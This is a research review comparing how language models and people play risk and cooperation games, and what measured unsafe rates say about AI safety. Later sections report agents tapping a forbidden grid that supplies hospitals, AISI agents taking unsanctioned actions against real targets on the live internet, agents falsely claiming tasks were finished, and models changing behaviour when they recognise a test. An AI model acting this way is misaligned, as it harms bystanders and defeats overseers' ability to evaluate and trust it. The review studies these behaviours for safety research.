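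| | People | Llama, no persona | Llama, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 764 | 100 | 800 |
| Average location | 4.94 | 4.26 | 5.48 |
| Standard deviation between players | 1.36 | 0.70 | 1.89 |
| Trials with an attack | 32.7% | 23.8% | 39.4% |
| Average points per trial | 11.40 | 11.62 | 12.29 |

Without a persona, the model chose safer locations than people and suffered fewer attacks, but earned about as much. It also responded to danger about as strongly as people did. Its average location was 1.5 steps lower with the more dangerous predator, compared with 1.4 steps for people.

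People in the race, by contrast, chose Unsafe about as often at the 90% cap as at the 60% cap. This may be because each person saw only one cap, while every forager met both predators dozens of times and could compare them.

The model's agents differed from one another about half as much as people did, both in their locations and in the risk preferences estimated from their choices. As in the race, this compares repeated runs of one model with hundreds of different people. Okada and colleagues added the personas to create more variety, but the average location then depended on the mix they chose, and half of the 800 agents had the risk-seeking persona. With equal numbers of all three personas, the average would have been 4.91, almost exactly the human figure.

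Agents with personas moved towards their partners' choices, as people do. The more cautious agent in a pair moved 0.67 steps on average, and the bolder one moved 0.36. Among people, the bolder partner moved more, by 0.54 steps compared with 0.34 for the more cautious partner.

The midpoint rule alone doesn't produce this. It can even reward the opposite, because a player who prefers location 4 and expects the partner to choose 8 gets closest to 4 by choosing 1. But some of the movement may be due to chance, because the researchers identified the cautious partner from earlier choices, and a player who has been unusually cautious for a while will tend to look more typical later.

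Okada and colleagues also tested for reciprocity, where a player gives way after seeing the partner do so. They estimated how a player's next move depends on the partner's last one, controlling for the distance between them. The estimate for people was −0.147, so when a bold partner moved back one step, a cautious player moved forward by about 0.15 steps. The estimate for agents was −0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero.

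The human figure is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it looks. Suppose two players ignore each other, and each chooses at random around a fixed average with the same amount of variation. A player who has just chosen an unusually high location will probably choose a lower one next. The partner's last move helps indicate how unusual the player's own choice was, so its coefficient in the regression is −0.33 even though neither player is reciprocating. If players tend to repeat their last choice, the coefficient is closer to zero. The gap between people and agents may therefore partly reflect differences in how much they repeat earlier choices.

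There is better evidence that the agents gave less weight to their partners' preferences than people did. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each player's choices, in which a weight of 0 means ignoring the partner and 1 means fully adopting the partner's preference. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the agents, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. The agent results come from a single AI model that played only with copies of itself.

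### Learning from losses

People in the foraging pairs also reacted more than the agents with personas to what had just happened to them. When they were level with their partner, people moved forward by about 0.17 steps after finding food and back by about 0.19 after an attack. The agents hardly moved in either case.

An earlier experiment found the opposite, that models react too strongly to the last outcome. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two small models of the time (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) choose between the same two options 100 times, with no opponent. Players had to learn what the options paid from the feedback after each choice, which showed the payoff they had received and the one they had missed.

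In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. The risky option is a little like Unsafe development, which usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss. A second task reversed the signs, so the risky option usually lost 1 point and occasionally gained 10. The models played either in a continuing chat or with a full list of past results in every prompt.

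| Player | Chose the risky option when it had a rare loss | Chose the risky option when it had a rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| Rule: choose whatever paid more last time | 90% | 10% |

People and models both tended to choose as if the rare event would not happen. They took the gamble with the rare loss and avoided the one with the rare gain, although in both cases the other option averaged 0.1 points more.

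But they arrived at these rates in different ways. The last row of the table shows how often a player who looked only at the previous result would take the risk. In the task with the rare loss, GPT-4o mini with the full list followed this rule in 98% of its choices, compared with 67% for people. In another task, where one option tended to pay when the other did not, both models followed the rule in every choice when they played as a chat, while people followed it in 58% of theirs.

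The difference is clearest after a large loss. Both models nearly always switched to the safe option on the next trial and mostly returned to the risky one a trial later. People reacted less at first, and chose the risky option again 67% of the time right after losing 10 points. They were least sensitive to the loss three trials after it happened, then became more wary for a while, as if another loss were due.

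GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The conflict with the foraging study still shows that language models don't all react strongly to recent losses. The foraging agents used a different model, and their personas specified how much risk to take, which may have kept their choices steady. The race can't resolve the conflict, because its players learned whether they had suffered a setback only after the game ended.

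### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Most comparisons between people and models in repeated games use the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models the game that the economist Pedro Dal Bó tested on people in 2005. Two players who cooperate get 65 points each, and two who defect get 35 each. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets 10.

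After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, as in the later part of the race. This probability determines whether players can gain by cooperating. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. If there is a 75% chance of another round, the game lasts four rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns an average of 4 × 65 = 260 points, while defecting from the start earns 100 + 3 × 35 = 205. If the chance is 50%, cooperating earns 130 and defecting earns 135. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium at 75% but not at 50%.

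| Chance of another round | Cooperation, people | Cooperation, average of six models | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% | 0% to 100% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% | 2% to 100% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% | 1% to 99% |

In the 75% condition, people and models cooperated at practically the same average rate. This agreement is a coincidence, because the models' average combines Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which cooperated 99% of the time, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which cooperated 1% of the time. Only GPT-4o, which cooperated 37% of the time, was close to people.

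People cooperated much more when another round was more likely, but the models' cooperation hardly increased. Anwar and Georgalos describe two earlier studies with similar results for models. Kasberger and colleagues found that the chance of another round barely affected how much two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated, and Akata and colleagues found the same for GPT-4.

Wording affected the models more than incentives did. A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a game that lasts exactly one round, and people cooperated about 10% of the time in both. The models cooperated 33% of the time when told that the probability of continuing was zero and 16% when told that there would be one round. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 100% and 38%. These figures are rough, since every model's rate in the one-round games is a multiple of 1/32 and so is probably based on about 32 choices.

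Zheng and colleagues also tested how well players adapt to an opponent by having them play rock-paper-scissors against two computer programs with predictable habits. People beat both programs on average. The models beat one but lost to the other by about six rounds out of 50, because they played much the same way against both.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played for 100 rounds. People cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 29% when their partner changed every round. None of the models showed a similar drop. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with the same partner (28%).

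This study is weaker evidence than the others because it includes no significance tests, and Gao and Raffo leave repeating each condition to future work. They also describe Phi's 28% with a fixed partner as relatively close to the human rate, although it is only half that rate. Still, the result for Qwen is too extreme to be chance, and it fits the pattern of models responding too little to the situation.

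### Selfish choices and dangerous choices

Defection is selfish but not necessarily dangerous, so it is not equivalent to Unsafe, even though both can benefit a player at the other's expense. The games differ in how a choice affects the player who makes it and everyone else.

| Game | Choice | Effect on the player | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Unsafe | Earns more each round, but may lose everything after winning | May lose the prize |
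| Foraging in pairs | Higher location | Larger rewards, but more attacks | Same as for the player |
| Learning from experience | Option with a rare loss | Usually gains a little, sometimes loses a lot | None |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Earns more in that round, whatever the other does | Earn less in that round |
| Shared fund | Pay nothing | Keeps more money, but makes a disaster more likely | Face the same disaster |

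In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is the riskier choice. With Dal Bó's payoffs, a cooperator gets 65 or 10 points in a round and a defector gets 100 or 35, depending on whether the other player cooperates or defects. A player who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome should therefore defect, whereas in the race, caution can lead to either choice.

A model that almost always cooperates may therefore be generous, trusting or trained to sound agreeable, and its cooperation rate doesn't show how it responds to danger. Likewise, a player can take large risks in the foraging game without being selfish, because a bold choice exposes both partners to the same attack and gives both the same reward. The agents with the risk-seeking persona were attacked on 58% of trials and still earned the most.

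### A shared fund against disaster

In the collective-risk game, which researchers designed as a simple model of climate policy, the selfish choice is also the dangerous one. In the version that Huynh and colleagues gave to models, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a known probability that a disaster wipes out all savings.

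If every player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units unless the disaster happens, which is worth an average of 36 units at a 10% risk and 4 units at a 90% risk. The group does best by paying nothing when the risk is below 50% and by paying exactly the target when the risk is above 50%.

Four of the five models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) paid about the same amount at every risk above zero. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%. The comparison is loose because Huynh and colleagues used the results of that earlier experiment instead of running their own human groups.

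Strong dislike of risk could explain why a model pays its share even when the risk is 10%, but not why some models still paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose money. In that case, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other three models paid 18 to 21 units each, and xAI's Grok 4.20 paid 37 of its 40.

Misunderstanding the game doesn't fully explain this either. The researchers separately asked the models whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments did not. Telling them that only their own final payoff mattered had more effect on their payments. Claude Haiku 4.5's payment at zero risk fell from 21 units to almost nothing, though it still paid its full share at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then distinguished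 low from high risk, paying 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

These results conflict with those from the race, where Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose Unsafe more often than people did, and less often as the risk cap rose. In the shared fund, the same model looks prudent and doesn't respond to the size of the risk. One possible reason is that an equal split is an obvious choice in the shared fund, whatever the risk, and the race has no equally obvious choice. When Huynh and colleagues removed the two phrases in the prompt that hinted at an equal split, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid exactly 2 units per round, an amount it could work out from the target.

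### Crisis games

War games are closer to what people usually mean by dangerous behaviour, since some of the options can start or widen a war. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first decided how to respond to a large group of Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group and what rules to set for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second part, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned their next response.

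GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same material. A single model played a whole team, writing out the discussion between its members before giving their decisions. The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions, and found no significant difference on 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. A count of matching actions weights these decisions the same as any other, so it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was the safest substitute for the experts. With only 48 human teams, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't mean that the rates were equal.

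In the first part, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The briefing told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. More worryingly, adding these priorities to the prompt made GPT-3.5 more likely to open fire.

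Personas had little effect in the war game, even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. In the race, changing one persona sentence made some models switch from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe. The set-ups may explain the difference. The race persona described a sole decision-maker choosing between two options with obvious labels. In the war game, personas described members of a team, and the models wrote discussions for them that had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony".

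The war game is also only loosely a repeated game. The first decision did not affect the second part, so a team could not provoke a response or repair a mistake. Some simulations between models allow both. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which five models ran countries through a 14-day crisis, responding to one another with 27 possible actions. All five escalated at first, and their later decisions followed no predictable pattern.

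*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with over 300 turns in total. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other and copies of themselves. Both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to a full nuclear attack. They could also signal one intention and act on another, so researchers can study bluffing in this game, which they can't do in the race. But the players were all models, and it is hard to call their decisions reckless or restrained without knowing what experts would have done in the same crises.

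### People against AI agents

In all of these comparisons, people and models played separately. Mixing different players can produce results that neither group would produce alone. Huynh and colleagues found this even when all the players were models. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target for the shared fund. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, usually because Qwen paid nothing in the last round and the others had not paid enough extra to cover the shortfall.

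Anwar and Georgalos had 180 participants play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2 and another 54 play one another. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. Everyone played seven games, with an 80% chance of another round after each round, and was paid real money for one of the games. The participants who played against GPT-5.2 knew that it was an AI.

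| Partner | Chat | Participants | Cooperation by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while people did so in 50% to 65%. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those. GPT-5.2 usually punished the defection, often until the game ended. An estimated 40% of the participants always defected.

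Most of this behavior would not have appeared if GPT-5.2 had played only against copies of itself. Its choices without chat mostly fit tit-for-tat, so two copies would probably have cooperated in almost every round, and the model's long punishments would not have appeared.

Mixed play also shows how people treat a partner that reliably cooperates. Whether they treat an AI worse than a person remains unclear, because the experiment had no group of people who played one another without chat. Anwar and Georgalos compare their result with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people cooperated with one another only 26% of the time without chat. But players in that experiment saw a false report of their partner's choice 10% of the time, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

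A single conversation before the game raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 points, but talking before every round added almost nothing more. Dvorak and Fehrler found that further conversation helped when people played each other. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people need the later conversations to repair cooperation after someone defects, and that GPT-5.2 so rarely defects first that such repair is seldom needed.

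The researchers also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The result for threats mainly shows that GPT-5.2 often did not carry out its own, and the data don't support it as a claim about people. When players could chat before every round, the researchers could check 108 threats against what happened next. They found threats in only 1.6% of the 849 sets of messages that people wrote to GPT-5.2 in that condition, or about 14, so at least 94 of the 108 threats must have come from GPT-5.2. An experiment with only human players could not have revealed the model's failure to carry out threats, and neither could self-play if the two copies never gave each other a reason to punish.

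Differences in location and chat time also weaken the comparison between partners. The participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 were at a laboratory in Lancaster, while those who played another person, or played GPT-5.2 without chat, were in Birmingham. People had 40 seconds before each round to chat with each other, but 120 seconds to chat with the AI because it replied more slowly. The effect of chat is probably too large to be explained by differences between two groups of British students, but such differences could explain the 8-point gap between an AI and a human partner. The researchers could have ruled out this explanation by running all four conditions in both laboratories.

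## What an unsafe rate says about safety

Over the first five rounds of the race, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. These rates would show that GPT-5-nano is the safer model only if a safe model would avoid Unsafe, the rates would be similar under other prompts, and play in the race predicted what a model does in real work. Pham and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion, writing that Safe and Unsafe are names for actions in the game and do not directly measure a model's general safety, its willingness to take risks or its fitness to work on its own.

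### What an Unsafe choice endangers

An Unsafe choice can make a player lose its own earnings and the rival lose the prize. It can't harm anyone else, because no one else is in the game. Most worries about unsafe AI concern harm to users or the public, and a player that readily risks its own points isn't necessarily a danger to either.

At the 10% cap, a high unsafe rate is sensible, since two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. At the 90% cap, the same behaviour would be ruinous. An unsafe rate averaged over the caps therefore combines decisions where Unsafe is sensible with decisions where it is reckless.

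The unsafe rate is also a poor measure of danger when comparing races with the same cap, because only a winner or tied winner can suffer a setback. Suppose two races at the 90% cap each last nine rounds. In the first, the winner chooses Unsafe five times and the loser four times. In the second, the winner chooses Unsafe every time and the loser never does. Half of all choices are Unsafe in both races, but the winner's chance of losing everything is 50% in the first and 90% in the second.

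A low unsafe rate may come from caution, a misreading of the rules or a bias toward the word "Safe". The model may also have taken the story seriously and avoided unsafe development to protect members of the public, who aren't part of the rules. Only this last explanation involves concern for others, and results from the race can't distinguish it from the rest.

Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by adding a cap of 0%. Unsafe would then be faster and pay more at no risk, so a model that still chose Safe could not be avoiding a setback. Huynh and colleagues included a zero-risk condition in the shared-fund game, and most models still paid. The researchers call nearly constant play across levels of risk a "default", and stress that the word describes behaviour, not internal reasoning. A model that is cautious by default looks safe in the race, but it might not detect an increase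 in danger.

Some games do include harm to people. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) had four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. The copies could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid for 10 units at a time. According to the prompt, the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and tapping it was forbidden and a major ethical violation. In two of the game's three versions, every copy began with enough power to survive without either source.

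Over 570 simulations, the 11 models differed greatly in how often they tapped the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never did, even when power was scarce. Agents using other models tapped it up to 36 times in one simulation, even when power was abundant. That many taps bring in 360 units, while four agents need only 52 to survive all 13 turns. Whichever model they used, almost no agents ever gave power to another.

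A high unsafe rate is much harder to excuse in this game than in the race, because the prompt states both the rule and the harm. A low rate is still ambiguous, because the prompt also makes clear which choice is wrong. The hospitals are also fictional, and a model might treat them as part of a game. Still, this design shows more about whether models will hurt people to reach a goal than one in which players can only hurt themselves and their rival's chances.

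### A rate under one prompt

A single persona sentence changed models' unsafe rates by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. An unsafe rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, so anyone using it to judge a model has to know which prompt the model will receive in deployment.

Being easy to steer is not a fault in itself, and a model in the race has no good reason to refuse a daring persona. The same obedience would be dangerous if the instruction led the model to hurt someone. The race never includes a harmful instruction, so it can't show whether a model would refuse one.

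Changes in presentation that give the model no instruction are more troubling. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) divides a decision problem into the features that determine its payoffs, *x*, and everything else about its presentation, *z*. Suppose the person judging the model prefers exactly one behaviour for each *x*. If the model behaves differently in two versions of the problem with the same *x*, then in at least one of them it is not behaving as that person prefers.

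A consistent model could still be reckless, for example if it chose Unsafe in every race, however researchers worded the game. A single preferred behaviour is also a strong assumption for the race, because the best choice depends on what the opponent will do.

To measure consistency, Dong and colleagues fit a simple rule that predicts a model's choices from *x* in some wordings of a problem. They then apply it to a new wording and compare it with a rule fitted to the choices in that wording. Suppose half of all decisions are at the 10% cap and half at the 90% cap. In one wording, the model chooses Unsafe at the low cap and Safe at the high one. In another, it always chooses Safe. The rule from the first wording correctly predicts half of the choices in the second, while a rule fitted to the second predicts them all. Their measure, the total variation distance, is 0.5 here, so the two rules'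 average scores can differ by at most 0.5 on any scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested five models on seven single-round problems, including the ultimatum game, a public goods game and choices between lotteries. Rules fitted to a model's choices under some wordings often predicted its choices less well under another. Having the models write out their reasoning helped on average, though not in every case, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others. The other four were fairly small or old, so current models may do better. But the test was lenient, because it changed only how the problems were presented.

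### From games to other tasks

An agentic task, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, differs from the race in its actions, goal, length and the people it affects. The nearest evidence on whether results from the race would carry over to such a task comes from comparisons between simpler tasks, and most of it is discouraging.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from standard economic questions and from strategic games. The two sets of estimates differed, so the answers to the questions did not directly carry over to the games. According to the paper, different preferences can also lead to the same action when the options don't distinguish between them. A model may therefore act the same way in two settings for different reasons, which would lead to different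 actions in a third.

Models' self-reports also predict their actions poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned personality questionnaire items into concrete situations and concluded that a model's questionnaire answers could not predict its responses to those situations. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) considers risk-taking the trait for which researchers have most consistently failed to find a link between self-reports and behavior. It describes an earlier experiment in which personas changed how models rated their own self-control but not how much risk they took in a card game. The personas in the race had a much larger effect, but they nearly named the option to pick.

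People do not take risks very consistently either. The same paper cites a large 2017 study by Frey and colleagues, in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their behaviour in different risk tasks was only weakly correlated. Okada and colleagues note that broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20, or 4% of the variance. So it would be surprising if one race predicted how a person takes risks at work, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to predict a model's behaviour any better.

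Some tendencies, however, can spread across very different tasks. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites research in which training a model on a narrow task made it misbehave in unrelated areas. But training produced that change, and the result doesn't show that the differences between models in the race would also spread to other tasks.

### Recognising a test

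A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. The race is easy to recognise as one because it has numbered rounds, points and options called Safe and Unsafe. If models choose Safe because it looks better in a test, their unsafe rates will be too low. If this affects some models more than others, the ranking may also be wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies from the same year. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being tested tend to behave more safely, and that such remarks caused the open model Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on one benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared open reasoning models' answers with and without such remarks, and also wrote part of the models' reasoning themselves. They found that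 the remarks had little effect on behaviour. Both findings could be correct, because Aranguri and Bloom's causal result covers only one model and one benchmark.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts in different models, and not always towards safety.

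Checking a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough to rule out that it behaved differently because it recognised a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios where an agent has a chance to misbehave, but they may still have noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that training on documents that describe how evaluations work can make a model score as safer without any such remark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concluded that a model's ability to detect a test is only weakly connected to whether its behaviour changes, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

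Two Gemini models never chose the option called Safe in the race at the 10% cap, so recognition did not lead every model to pick it. Recognition could still have lowered the unsafe rates of the more cautious models. Testing this would require a version of the race that looks like ordinary work, such as a series of software release decisions with the same payoffs.

### Unsafe acts by agents at work

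Evaluators have also observed agents taking unsafe actions that nobody had offered them as an option. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, August 2026).

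| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These counts are closer to what people mean by unsafe behaviour than anything in the race, but they are harder to turn into a rate. Every decision in the race is an opportunity to choose Unsafe, whereas an agent in AISI's runs could take any number of actions, and nobody can count the harmful ones it might have taken but didn't. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a total of 44 runs, but even if those runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of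 up to about 7% of runs.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

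AISI's account includes no human baseline, so its counts can't show whether security professionals given the same challenge, access and faulty instructions would have taken fewer unsanctioned actions, or none. The race does have a human baseline, but the action it measures hurts no bystander.

Agents at work can also fail in ways that the race excludes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, persistent memory and command-line access. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not. A player in the race can't misreport its progress, because the game engine keeps the score.

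The two sets of results can't be used to test whether behavior in games is linked to behavior in agentic work, because the tasks were different and neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was in the race. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had some of the lowest unsafe rates in the race, while its Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs. This contrast shows that a developer's record in one setting is a poor guide to how its other models behave in another.

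A proper test would measure both unsafe rates and unsanctioned actions in the same models. With seven models, the correlation between the two would have to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Researchers would therefore need many more models to detect a link, unless it is much stronger than the evidence from simpler tasks suggests.

### Screening models

Games are attractive for screening because they are cheap to run, quick to score and easy to repeat. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* presents 38 games designed so that others could run them on each new model and check for changes in its behaviour. A model whose unsafe rate jumped from 20% to 80% after an update would deserve a closer look, even if the rate's meaning were unclear.

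*GT-HarmBench* comes closer to measuring safety because it scores the result for everyone in its high-stakes scenarios. Fifteen models reached the best collective outcome in 61% of 1,535 cases. Both sides cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and in 77% of the games of Chicken, in which each side gains by standing firm but both lose badly if neither gives way. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on some of the scenarios, the overall score varied by 1.6 points. More capable models did not reliably do better, so a general test of ability could not replace this benchmark.

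A stable score shows that the test measures something consistently, but the models could be responding consistently to the style of the scenarios. Repeating the same scenarios can't reveal whether they are. Researchers would need to check whether models with better scores also cause less harm in agentic tasks.

A pass mark for the unsafe rate in the race would be worse than no test. If a company accepted only models with an unsafe rate below 30%, it would favour a model that avoids the word "Unsafe" over one that takes a sensible gamble at the 10% cap and plays Safe at the other two caps. Developers could also meet the requirement by training a model to pick the option called Safe. The race is more useful for finding specific faults, such as ignoring the risk cap, losing track of the score or changing choices when the options are renamed. Passing those checks would not show how a model treats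 people.

### Models as stand-ins for people

If models played like people, researchers could test many versions of the race before paying anyone to play it. They could give one player a head start, shrink the prize or hide the opponent's choices, then recruit people only for the most promising versions. According to position papers that Pham and colleagues cite, such pilot studies are the most defensible use of simulated participants, unless researchers have validated the models against the relevant population.

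There is some evidence that models behave like people in experiments. Pham and colleagues report that Aher and colleagues ran four well-known experiments with models and reproduced the human pattern in three. In the fourth, the models were more accurate than people. In simulated markets, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reproduced the broad difference between two kinds of market, but the models used a narrower range of strategies than people had.

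*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open models with people who had played a large repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. The model selected for the comparison matched the group's level of cooperation over time, which fell early and then stabilized, but it did not reproduce how individual people behaved.

A similar average unsafe rate could mislead researchers who use a model in place of people to pilot a study of the race. Suppose they want to know what would happen if companies couldn't see each other's last choice, and they pick GPT-5.4-nano because its average unsafe rate is close to people's. The opponent's last choice had far less weight in predicting this model's play than in predicting people's. The pilot might therefore show no effect from hiding that choice, and the researchers might drop a version of the race that would have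 changed how people play.

Pham and colleagues use the human results as a reference for models and do not treat the models as replacements for participants. Larger models may not choose more like people. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), which simulates aggression in children, cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which larger models did not make more human-like choices. Better reasoning could even widen the gap between models and people in some games, if people's choices depend on mistakes or habits that a stronger model doesn't share.

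The dispute is partly about whether the simulation is meant to be a pilot for a human experiment or a replacement for it. A pilot only has to help researchers choose which experiments to run, and the human experiment that follows can correct its errors, which can't happen if the simulation replaces that experiment. For the race, the existing data support using a model as a pilot only for questions on which that model has already matched people, and those questions least need a pilot.

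### Policy on AI races

Fernández Domingos and Han draw a policy lesson from the human results alone. They argue that competition changes the value of taking a risk, so developers may act unsafely even if they understand the danger and don't enjoy risk. They recommend reducing the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour through transparency, coordination, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. They also suggest experiments with liability, a coordinated slowdown and ways to stop developers who have fallen behind from catching up by unsafe means.

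Two of their findings support this. The opponent's last choice was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice, and raising the risk cap from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. So a regulator who only told developers that their own risks were high might achieve little. The experiment did not test whether weaker competition would reduce Unsafe choices.

The case for transparency is particularly uncertain. Players in the race could already see each other's choices and progress, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. If people copy the unsafe behaviour they see, transparency could spread it. Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts more danger when teams know one another's capabilities, and Eriksen and Kvaløy's participants took less risk when they couldn't see what winners had done. But a strategy such as Conditional Safe works only if players can see and respond to an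 Unsafe choice. An experiment that showed rivals' choices to some pairs and hid them from others would test which effect is stronger.

Who bears the risk also matters, since a real accident could hurt people who had no say in the decision. Participants might have been more careful if a setback had also cost a bystander money, or less careful if it had cost only the bystander. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game leaves out effects on bystanders, along with regulators, reputations and uncertainty about what rivals can do.

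In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) explored policy directly by having three copies of a model play a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer chose whether to make its product safe, the regulator whether to enforce the rules, and the user whether to trust the product. In one version, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation.

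The payoffs favour conditional trust, strict regulation and safe development when enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff only slightly. If users and developers cooperate, a strict regulator earns 3.5 units, while a lenient one loses the users' trust and earns nothing. Under a strict regulator, a developer earns 3.5 units from a safe product and 2.5 from an unsafe one. In the single-round games, copies of GPT-4o mostly chose trust, enforcement and safe development when trust was conditional. Copies of Mistral Large showed little trust. The payoffs alone can't explain this reluctance in the version where even an unsafe product has some value, because users there never earn less from conditional trust than from refusing to trust.

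A government that used only one of these models could therefore have concluded either that publishing regulators' reputations works or that it doesn't, depending on the model. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's choices may reflect the attitudes to AI in its training data. If so, the simulation would partly reproduce opinions people had already expressed, and would be a weak guide to how they would respond to a new rule.

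They also propose a different use: predicting how AI agents would act if organisations used them to help draft rules. The models would be doing the work themselves, so they wouldn't need to resemble people. Researchers would, however, need to test the same model the organisation intends to use, with the same instructions and powers.
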